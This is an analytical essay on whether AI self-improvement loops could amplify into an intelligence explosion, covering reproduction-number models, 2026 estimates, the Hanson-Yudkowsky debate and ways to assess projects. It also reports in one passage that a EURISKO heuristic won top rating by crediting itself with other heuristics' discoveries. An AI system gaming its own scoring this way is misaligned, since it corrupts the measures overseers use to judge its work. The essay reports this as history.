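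He ran the same model with different values of a, placing AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 for illustration:

| Recursive gain a | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Does the loop ever amplify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 24.0 | 96.0 | No |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | No |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | Yes, but it ends well before AGI |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Yes, until after superintelligence |

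Burtsev chose these values himself, and nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ directly, so the results are not forecasts. But in the second row, a loop that never amplifies still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, so 1 is not the line between important and unimportant loops.

A new approach to AI could raise the limit and restart the amplification, so one project might go through several bursts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a burst to end early. First, AI might speed up only part of the work. If training takes two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost roughly halves and then stops falling until AI can improve the other step too. Second, the thing that AI is improving might have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical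 maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

Both are most likely where results are easy to check, because these economists expect AI to help most there at first. A company might see its AI make the next model run faster, see that model bring another speedup, and conclude that it has a Birch. But if the AI can't also help with the slow, expensive work of inventing new architectures, the company has an Alder in a temporary period of fast progress.

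### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the loop already sustains itself. In their version of the condition, the product of three factors has to exceed 1:

1. how much better AI software gets for each increase in research effort
2. how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort
3. how much each improvement in software adds to AI capability

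For the first factor, which is the same ratio as Forethought's r, they took a value of 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the staff and chips that go into research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They had almost no evidence on the second factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

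The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that gain is 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them about ten times as productive. The economists' condition has the same form as Burtsev's R, so dividing 9 by 15 gives an R of about 0.6.

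Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the speed-up, and engineers' work is only part of research. In a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

The threshold is also uncertain, because the tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining. A 2026 estimate for all of model development is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the first factor is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point. The loop would then already sustain itself if Anthropic's engineers were right about their fourfold speed-up, but not if the true figure was twofold.

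An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise, because the last few points may have been worth much more to researchers than the first few. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. On balance, the evidence puts R below 1 in September 2026, but the margin is not large enough to rely on for long.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled what would happen if AI took over more of the work. Their model adds two sources of feedback: research in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. When AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth in their simulation reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. This is compatible with an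 R of 0.6 today, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop while people still do much of the research, and the six years begin once people no longer do.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI companies learn which ideas work by running experiments, which take computing power. About 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went into experiments and other work apart from final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

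Forethought's report offers several replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Small experiments can stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and switch to methods that need few chips, such as better prompting. Yudkowsky had made the general point in 2013 that an intelligent agent looks for a way round an obstacle, unlike uranium bricks, which don't push a reactor's control rod back out.

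The second of these replies works only if methods that succeed in small experiments also succeed in large ones, and there is some evidence that many do not. In a study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some past progress must therefore have come from methods that help only in larger training runs, and that progress might stop if the runs stopped growing. In the most extreme version, capability stops rising altogether once the algorithms have advanced too far ahead of the chips. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they knew that more chips were coming. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different methods and found them.

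Researchers have not settled whether a shortage of computing power would prevent a software explosion. Two economists' estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for such a shortage were inconclusive. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their 2026 model "if task automation advances sufficiently fast", but researchers also disagree about whether it can advance that fast without more chips. This objection should lower an assessor's estimate more than any other objection to a software explosion, and it is why Eth and Davidson halved their range for r.

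Training time is a separate bottleneck. If each new model takes months to train, even AI researchers who think a hundred times faster than people have to wait. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make a training run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more powerful model. In Burtsev's model, a long training run affects τ but not R, so it slows amplification without preventing it.

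### Thorstad's doubts and the missing example

Rising research difficulty prevents an intelligence explosion only if it outpaces the growth in AI's contribution. The usual argument that an explosion would run out of ideas is that steady progress, in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, has required more and more researchers. Both models already include these diminishing returns, Burtsev's as σ and Eth and Davidson's as the number of papers each doubling takes. In Eth and Davidson's example, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, and progress still accelerates.

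In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad put the burden of proof on the hypothesis's defenders. He argued that the hypothesis "rests on undersupported growth assumptions" and that its leading philosophical defenders had not supplied the support. One of them was Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) and used "recalcitrance" to mean the difficulty of improving a system further. According to a summary of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom inferred from the history of hardware and software that intelligence had been doubling every 18 months, and that recalcitrance would therefore fall as systems became more powerful. Thorstad replied that intelligence had grown much more slowly than hardware over fifty years of exponential hardware improvement, so recalcitrance had been rising.

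Thorstad seems right about Bostrom's inference, because a doubling of computing power is not a doubling of intelligence. It is less clear how much this matters for the loop, because progress that looks slow on one scale can look fast on another, as with chess ratings. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their condition gives the same answer whatever scale one uses for capability, because it depends only on the software improvement at one end of the loop and the extra research at the other. Evidence is still needed, as Thorstad argues. Since he wrote, economists have replaced the assumption with estimates, some above 1 and some below.

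El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that sixty years after Good's paper there was still no example of sustained, autonomous self-improvement. He said that every experiment designed to produce it had yielded modest gains that levelled off after a round or two. He also said that improvements were becoming more expensive. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

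The exam results are weak evidence because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as scores approach it. The missing example is better evidence, at least against anyone who expects an explosion from any program that can rewrite itself. But for nearly all of those sixty years, AI contributed almost nothing to AI research, so a was close to zero and R could not have been anywhere near 1. AI has clearly helped its developers for only about two years, and a loop that had just crossed the threshold might look ordinary for longer than that.

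A believer could use this reply to explain away any amount of ordinary progress. Measuring the terms of R directly avoids this problem, because a low value would then count against the believer's view.

### Measuring the terms in one project

An assessor with full access to a company could try to measure each term as follows:

| Term | What to measure | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| a (gain) | Extra research progress when teams use the new model instead of the old one, with every useful result put to use | Staff surveys, which are hard to interpret |
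| χ (closure) | Share of that gain still present in the next model after testing and integration | Nothing |
| σ (hardening) | Extra effort needed for each further gain of the same size, with the AI's help held constant | Rough averages for the industry |
| τ (delay) | Time from researchers' first use of a model to their first use of the successor it helped build | Release dates |
| v (speed) | Rise in capability per year | Test results for released models |

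The gain a is the hardest to measure. A new model may score better on every task without being any better at improving AI, which would be only weak self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to an AI system its "improver". To test for a better improver, a developer could give successive models the same starting system and budget, and see whether the later models improve that system more.

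To estimate σ, the company would need records of what it spent on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI for research, and little on the computing power companies have used to train models since 2024. A company could learn how far a shortage of chips holds research back by randomly assigning different amounts of labour and computing power to its teams. That would be expensive, so the economists also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

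Outsiders can't observe χ at all, because companies don't publish their failed experiments and rejected proposals. They can't observe a or σ for a single company either, and release dates are a poor guide to τ because researchers may use a model for months before the public does. Outsiders observe v best, but v drops out of R. A critic who has only benchmark charts, even steep ones, therefore has almost no information about whether the loop amplifies.

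The company itself doesn't need separate values for a and χ, because R depends only on their product. It can estimate that product from how much each new model speeds up the work that ends up in the next one. But it gets only one estimate per generation. With a six-month delay, four estimates take two years, and if R is changing over that time, the early ones may be out of date.

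## Deciding whether to assess a project, a company or the whole industry

The reproduction number R describes a single loop, so measuring it inside one company makes sense only if most of the loop runs there. Improvements often spread to other companies. A laboratory publishes a training method, sells a coding tool or loses a researcher to a rival, and the rival's next model may in turn help the first laboratory. If enough of the gain spreads this way, a company could look like an Alder on every internal measurement and still be part of an explosion.

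Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in late 2008, in the blog posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected one AI system to become far more capable than everything else, while Hanson expected an industry in which no single project decides the outcome.

### One system that outruns everyone

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of foom as a "fast, local increase in capability". Local means that it happens in one system, which ends up far smarter than anything else. If he is right, an assessor needs to find only the project that builds that system.

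Miller's version of this picture has three premises:

1. The AI's intelligence consists of computer code that is easy to alter.
2. The AI can quickly test whether an alteration makes it smarter.
3. Above some threshold of intelligence the alterations feed on each other, and one team can reach that threshold first.

Today's language models fit the first two premises badly. Their abilities depend on billions of numerical weights that nobody can edit line by line, and pretraining is slow. Only the software around a model is easy to alter and test, and Ord expects improvements there to run out soon.

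A team that reached the threshold first would also have to stay ahead. Yudkowsky thought it would, because improvements tend to stay where they arise. AI programs in 2008 differed so much that one could hardly use what another had learned. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program. An AI could likewise rewrite its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. Yudkowsky accepted that very sophisticated AIs might trade such improvements, but he expected the explosion to start before any AI was that sophisticated.

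That argument is weaker now because most leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer. A method that improves one model often improves another, and developers can train a model on text that a different model wrote. But a company can still stop its improvements from spreading by keeping them secret. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies use their new systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

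### Many firms with a small part each

Hanson told Muehlhauser that he would instead assume a whole AI industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product, competes with several others to make that part, and improves it a little at a time.

In 2008, Hanson imagined a start-up called UberTool to test the idea that a single project could set off a Singularity. UberTool's tools help to improve each other. The company sells almost nothing and keeps the improved tools for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that tools do sometimes improve each other in bursts, but that the bursts usually end quickly, and no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

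Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that built such tools for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a key idea, but good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

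Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because the tools improved but the human brains inventing them stayed the same. In Burtsev's terms, the recursive gain was low, so we can learn little from the case about a loop in which the inventor improves too. AI might also supply the large community. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But those researchers would still lack the outside users who discover what doesn't work.

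The size of the rest of the world is another obstacle. Miller's book *Singularity Rising* illustrates this with a James Bond villain who develops superweapons on a private island. The villain and a few henchmen are very unlikely to out-invent every other weapons developer in the world, an argument Miller credits to Hanson. In a passage quoted in Hanson's *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Miller writes that an AI would have to win a race against all of humanity "before humanity completes its next stride". Miller thought that a sufficiently smart AI could do this, but that one only a bit brighter than von Neumann had no chance.

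Suppose Birch does a tenth of the world's AI research. It has to become nine times as productive to match everyone else combined. It might need a smaller increase, because it can read its rivals' papers while hiding its own results.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens if early wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors can copy each other, share technical standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added how quickly a competitor can turn its output into its next input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. An assessor can check most of these conditions without settling the wider dispute.

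### How often technology jumps

Miller conceded to Muehlhauser that an intelligence explosion would be "a sharp break with all past technological developments", so the record of past technology supports Hanson. Muehlhauser answered that there are other records to consult. Yudkowsky, for example, reads the evolution of the human brain as evidence for an explosion. Muehlhauser preferred to treat each record as a model and combine the models.

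AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in past technological progress in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In 2007, for example, chess programs made a bit over five years' progress at once. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely ones, though it had not finished looking.

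It then considered reasons why AGI might be an exception:

- **Human evolution.** Humans achieved vastly more than other apes after a short time in evolutionary terms. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans excel at. Human success may also have come from sharing ideas through language, which would fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's.
- **One simple algorithm.** If intelligence depends on a single insight, whoever finds it might leap ahead. But people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare.
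- **Copying.** A company with one AGI could soon run a great many. But this is true of all software, and the new copies usually replace copies of something only slightly worse.

AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing, but it regards the question as open.

This evidence counts against the idea of one project leaping past everyone overnight. It has much less bearing on whether R can exceed 1, because each cycle of an amplifying loop may be only slightly faster than the last, and AI Impacts would not strictly count that as a jump. The group is separately doubtful because positive feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate the world. It said it could change its mind if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Economists have since built such models, with mixed results.

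Hanson, who believes innovation is gradual, doubts that AI will be "lumpy" enough to arrive without much warning, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. But *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he says that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and may then grow as fast as in his model of software workers. This would be a Singularity even if no single project could set one off.

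### AI research as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described how an intelligence explosion might happen without any self-improving system. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, treats AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation and image recognition, and argues as follows:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate human tasks bit by bit.
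2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will automate AI research bit by bit.

By 2019, programs were searching for better settings, training algorithms and network designs. People still decided what the programs should search through, but even partial automation could speed up the testing of human ideas. AI technology improves faster as more of these tools come into use, although no tool improves itself. Drexler calls this kind of recursive improvement "systemic, not internal to distinct systems" and considers it the shortest route to an intelligence explosion, because an AI that rewrites itself would be harder to build.

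If Drexler is right, someone who examines the tools one at a time will never find a dangerous one. A program that tunes training settings, for example, can't do anything else.

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued against expecting such a world. He thought an AI that matched people at biology research would need a whole mind, and could therefore learn many other jobs. He compared expecting otherwise to expecting a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers. Language models have partly proved him right, since a single model can translate, summarise and write code. But companies also adapt these general models to narrow roles, as one would expect from Drexler's account.

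*How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguishes Hanson's argument that innovations are rarely big from Drexler's argument that tasks can be split up. Drexler's critics mostly dispute his claim about tasks. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expects separate services to come first, but a single unified agent to outperform them at most tasks later. Hanson answers with the economics of "make or buy". Firms tend to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, buying from smaller specialists is usually more efficient, which is why most scholars reject Marx's prediction that unregulated firms would grow into giants.

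That reasoning may support large units in AI research, even if it supports small ones elsewhere. A laboratory's research tools have to work closely with its unreleased models, and a contract with an outside supplier could expose its secrets. So Hanson's economics is compatible with a few companies that each run most of the loop themselves.

### The coding assistant

A coding assistant is hard to classify because the same product, sold at the same price and with the same brochure, can fall into both categories. For a bank that uses it to maintain payroll software, it is only a useful system. If an AI laboratory uses it to write the code that trains the next model, it is also an input to the self-improvement loop.

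If the seller is itself an AI laboratory, the unit to assess is the whole company, not just the product team. The product team may do no AI research, but the company's researchers use what it makes, and improvements pass back and forth between the two teams. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 per cent of approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

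An independent seller is harder to judge. Selling something that AI researchers use can't be enough for Singularity potential, because they also use electricity and office chairs. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies are arguably part of some feedback loop. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. They think AI may differ in how much it contributes to its successors, since it takes over a growing share of the work. An assessor therefore needs to know how much the seller's product contributes to AI research and whether the resulting advances improve the product in return.

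### Two laboratories that amplify only together

Burtsev extended his model to several laboratories whose improvements reach each other through publications, shared software, staff who change jobs, or access to the same models. Take two invented laboratories, Cedar and Elm. Each has an internal R of 0.6, so neither loop amplifies alone. Each also passes on improvements to the other, with a strength of 0.5:

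| | From Cedar | From Elm |
|---|---|---|
| **To Cedar** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **To Elm** | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Each entry is the research gain that reaches the receiving laboratory, divided by how fast research gets harder there. Now suppose Cedar makes an improvement of size 1. After one trip round the loop, 0.6 of it comes back at Cedar and 0.5 turns up at Elm. On the next trip, Cedar gets 0.6 × 0.6 from itself and 0.5 × 0.5 from Elm, which makes 0.61:

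| Trips | Cedar if isolated | Cedar if linked | Elm if linked | Linked total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.666 | 0.665 | 1.331 |

The total grows by 10 per cent a trip, so the pair has a combined reproduction number of 1.1. Mathematicians call this number the spectral radius of the matrix. Burtsev finds that a group of laboratories amplifies if the spectral radius is above 1, even if every laboratory's own value is below 1. He states this result for loops without delay, although his simulations include delays.

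Cedar's staff could easily miss what was happening. The effect they see at their own laboratory drops to 0.6 at first and doesn't get back above 1 until the eighth trip. If each trip takes half a year, that is four years.

A laboratory's shortfall is the amount by which its internal value is below 1. Two laboratories amplify as a pair if the product of the transfers between them is greater than the product of their shortfalls. Here the transfers give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the shortfalls give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the pair amplifies. If Elm passed nothing back, the product of the transfers would be zero, and the combined value would stay at 0.6 however much Cedar supplied.

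The same test works for an independent seller of coding assistants. Suppose its internal value is 0.2 and its main customer is a laboratory with an internal value of 0.7. Their shortfalls from 1 multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the laboratory only buys the assistant, there is no amplification. But if the seller builds each new assistant on the laboratory's latest model, improvements also flow back. With transfers of 0.5 each way, the product of the transfers is 0.25, which exceeds 0.24, so the combined value is just over 1. The seller would then have helped complete an amplifying loop, even though its own value of 0.2 looks harmless.

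Burtsev also simulated three ways of organising the industry, each with three participants. He used the same illustrative thresholds for AGI and superintelligence as in his model of a single loop:

| | Closed laboratories | Open exchange | Competing blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values at the start | Leader at 1, others below | All below 1 | All below 1 |
| Transfer between participants | Weak | Strong | Uneven |
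| Research effort | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay (years) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Years to AGI | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Years from AGI to superintelligence | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

In Burtsev's simulations, open exchange involves the least research effort but the shortest transition from AGI to superintelligence. Leaks can therefore push the industry as a whole over the threshold, even though they make it harder for one project to outrun the rest, as Hanson argued. Burtsev chose all the inputs, and nobody has measured the transfers between real laboratories, so the simulations show only that this is possible.

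The estimate of about 0.6 for R in 2026 rests partly on industry-wide figures, so it already includes some of what laboratories learn from each other. Adding 0.5 for transfers would count some of them twice and exaggerate the total.

### Where to draw the boundary

An assessor can start with one improvement and follow its effects until they lead to better AI research. Everything involved along the way belongs in the unit being assessed. Burtsev includes the human researchers, the computing equipment, the testing procedures and the organisations that put new models to use.

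If the path stays inside one project, the assessor can examine only that project. Hanson's hypothetical UberTool is the purest example, since it sells almost nothing and uses its tools to improve its tools. A real start-up that worked this way would deserve the same attention even if it were small, especially if it published little. In a large laboratory the path usually crosses several teams, so it is better to assess the company than any single project within it.

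If the project supplies AI developers, the assessor should also examine its links with them, mainly how much faster the customers' research goes than it would with the next-best product, and whether the customers' improvements come back to the supplier. The comparison with the next-best product can change the verdict on the coding assistant. If a rival sells one that is just as good, the laboratory can switch, and the loop amplifies with or without the original seller. Stopping that seller would then achieve nothing, and the regulator would have to look at the market for coding assistants instead.

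The assessment can mostly exclude electricity companies at this stage because, in Burtsev's basic model, a shortage of power limits which systems a company can deploy but doesn't change R. Chip suppliers are harder to exclude, because more computing power can sometimes strengthen the loop, and better AI can help to design the next chip.

The whole industry is the right unit to assess when laboratories quickly adopt each other's improvements. Assessing it is mainly a job for regulators, because investors decide about one company at a time and developers know little about their rivals' internal research. A regulator who inspected Cedar and Elm separately would find an R of 0.6 at each and pass both.

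## Judging a project before it has results

An investor who has only a business plan must look for facts that tend to go with a high R, because nobody can measure R until there is a system with an improvement to follow round the loop. Eight such facts are visible, at least in principle, when a project starts: its stated aim, the breadth of its tasks, whether its output is itself AI research, whether its system will have access to its own training process, how quickly and cheaply its staff can test an improvement, its computing power, its staff, and its secrecy.

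Nobody can test these signals on a project that set off an intelligence explosion, because none has. The nearest substitutes are projects whose systems now help to build their successors. Researchers can look back and check whether the signals would have identified those projects early, and how many harmless ones they would have flagged too.

### What a proposal reveals

A project's stated aim affects where its founders send money and people. A company that sets out to automate AI research will probably put any improvements it makes back into that research. But founders can state an aim without making progress toward it. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to list every active AGI project in the world. One entry was Kimera, an Oregon company that in 2016 had unveiled "the first commercially deployable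 artificial general intelligence technology", a personal assistant similar to Siri. Another, ORBAI, had about five staff at most and intended to reach AGI by 2025. The survey separately lists projects that professed an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it, including a collection of programs whose highlights were a Tetris player and some genetic algorithms. Founders can also leave an aim out. Most of the companies in the survey did not mention profit as a goal, and a founder who expects a regulator to read the proposal could likewise omit self-improvement.

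Breadth matters because AI research involves many kinds of work. If a system can do only one of them, people must do the rest at human speed, which limits the recursive gain. But a company can make a system look broad by choosing the demonstration tasks, and many harmless products, such as office assistants, are broad. Narrow systems can also contribute to recursive improvement, as Sakana AI's DiscoPOP did.

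The most direct sign that a project could feed a loop of self-improvement is that it produces AI research, such as training methods, code for training runs, or designs for AI chips. Without any such output, the recursive gain is close to zero. Every university group in machine learning also produces this kind of research, but most of these groups improve somebody else's model without making their own next paper easier to write. A company would struggle to fake this sign for long, because an assessor can ask which researchers use the output and then talk to them. A company could more easily hide it by describing the same tool as internal software.

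A system with access to its own training process can change the code and start a new run without waiting for an engineer, which shortens the generation time. At the proposal stage, though, this access is only a permission, which the company can grant as soon as the assessment is over. Harmless software can have the same permission. For example, a spam filter modifies itself when it retrains every night on the latest mail.

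Fast, cheap tests also shorten the loop and let a company try more ideas. An assessor can ask the staff to test one proposed improvement and time how long it takes, though the staff may choose an easy one. Programs that teach themselves board games have some of the best tests, since every game ends in a clear result, but a stronger Go program does little to help build the next generation of AI.

Computing power is the hardest signal to fake, because buying and running chips produces invoices and electricity bills. This is partly why lawmakers use it as a trigger for rules. A project without much computing power can't run many experiments. However, a company can conceal some of its computing power by renting from several suppliers, and a large cluster doesn't always indicate an AI project, since weather services and film studios have them too.

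In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws (2017) randomised what investors could see about start-ups and found that they responded more strongly to information about the founders than to signs of commercial progress. Founders matter for the loop because people who have trained leading models know unpublished techniques. But Alder and Birch both had such founders, so this experience does not distinguish them, and a famous adviser may do little for a project beyond lending it their name.

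Secrecy helps a project stay ahead by keeping its improvements from rivals. Most companies also behave this way. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that were active in 2017 but had no public presence then. They suggested that some had deliberately worked in secret, or that the founders had not yet made a website.

### Four projects on the day they began

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on EURISKO, a program that searched for useful ideas by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. One rule was to look at the extreme cases of anything interesting. The program stored its heuristics in the same format as the ideas they worked on, so heuristics could rewrite other heuristics and themselves. Lenat had it design fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction game. It ran simulated battles overnight, and in the morning he weeded out the poor results. Its fleets of slow,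 heavily armed ships won the American championship in 1981 and, after the organisers had changed the rules, in 1982.

EURISKO stalled, though its design would have alarmed an assessor in 1976. The program produced better methods of discovery, had full access to its own workings and could quickly test each change. Only its computing power was unimpressive. Some of its new heuristics were good, but they did not lead to enough further good ones. One reached the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other heuristics' discoveries, so a high rating did not reliably show that a heuristic was useful. Lenat, who created EURISKO, gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for its tournament win.

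In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why Lenat's program stalled. Yudkowsky blamed the crude way it modified itself, by simple rules or blind variation. Hanson preferred Lenat's own explanation, that the program contained too little knowledge about the world.

Lenat acted on that diagnosis in 1984 by starting Cyc. He planned for his staff to type in common-sense knowledge, fact by fact, until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. An assessor would have noticed the project's enormous breadth and promised take-off, but also that every improvement took human labour. A fair verdict would have been "a useful system, with an outside chance of something more". In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 350 person-years. By 2017 it had taken well over 1,000, with most of the work still done by hand. The take-off never came, but Cyc did find customers, including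 American defence agencies that used it to analyse terrorism.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the trade ministry launched in 1982, had resources that Lenat lacked: ten years, a new research institute, engineers from the country's big computer companies and eventually about $400 million. The goal was a parallel computer that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. The plans also included intelligent tools for designing chips and writing programs, which would have let the computer help design its successors. Many people treated the project as a Birch, or at least as a threat. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about it in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), and the American and British governments started their own programmes in response. The Japanese engineers built working parallel machines, but ordinary processors soon caught up with the specialised ones,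 and faster logical inference did not enable the machines to hold a conversation. In 1992 the ministry made the software available for free.

OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, would not have seemed likely to set off a Singularity. The company trained it for a month on eight graphics chips to predict the next word in some 7,000 unpublished books. The researchers wanted to do better at tasks such as answering questions about a passage, with fewer hand-labelled examples. The model worked only with text, had no access to its own training and contributed nothing to AI research, and OpenAI published the method and the code. Its one notable feature was its test, prediction error on unseen text, which scores every change within hours without anyone having to mark answers.

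An assessor who looked at the whole company would have been more concerned. OpenAI had said from early on that it was trying to build AGI, its founders had pledged $1 billion, and it employed some of the best-known researchers in the field. But no proposal included the path from text prediction to AI research. In 2020, GPT-3 turned out to be able to write short programs, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version on code, and from then on its models could help write the software used to build their successors, a step towards the automated research that the company now pursues.

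| | EURISKO, 1976 | Cyc, 1984 | Fifth Generation, 1982 | GPT, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious stated aim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the company's |
| Broad range of tasks | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Text only |
| Output is AI research | Yes, for its own use | Not at first | In part | No |
| Access to its own workings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fast, cheap tests | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Large computing power | No | No | Yes | Only the company's |
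| Likely verdict at the start | Birch | Probably Alder | Birch | Alder |
| What happened | Stalled | Modest product | Missed its main goals | Led to research agents |

Ambition and self-modification were the worst predictors of how these four projects turned out. The three with grand aims came to little, and the only program that could rewrite itself stalled, while GPT had neither feature. Four cases prove little, and people remember these partly because their results were so far from what observers expected.

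### What the lists of AGI projects missed

Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, have twice tried to list all existing AGI projects, which makes a larger test possible. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 in 30 countries. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched more widely and found 72 in 37 countries. A project on the 2020 list had to either describe itself as working on AGI or be trying to build something that researchers would regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also needed some visible activity in the previous three years.

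Two of the 72 projects (just under 3 per cent), OpenAI and DeepMind, "matter now" in the sense that they train leading models that their own researchers use in their work. A looser definition might also include Microsoft Research AI, Facebook's CommAI, Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab, because their parent companies have since released large language models. This would bring the total to six, or about 8 per cent. Most of the others were small companies and university projects little known outside the field.

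Size would have been a much better guide than membership of the list. The survey names as its four largest projects OpenAI, DeepMind, and two brain-simulation efforts in Lausanne that have since ended, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. An assessor who watched only those four would have caught both projects that matter on the strict count, with two false positives instead of 70. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that size might mislead, because they used it only as a rough stand-in for a project's capacity to build AGI, which they could not measure from public sources.

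The omissions are more troubling. The survey excluded groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were so many that they would have swamped the results. But deep learning is the method behind all of today's leading models, so the rule made the list depend on what deep-learning groups said about themselves. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered Google Brain and left it out as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI", three years after its researchers had helped to invent the transformer. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

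No list of projects made before 2021 could have included Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded that year. Someone who tracked people instead of projects might have anticipated it.

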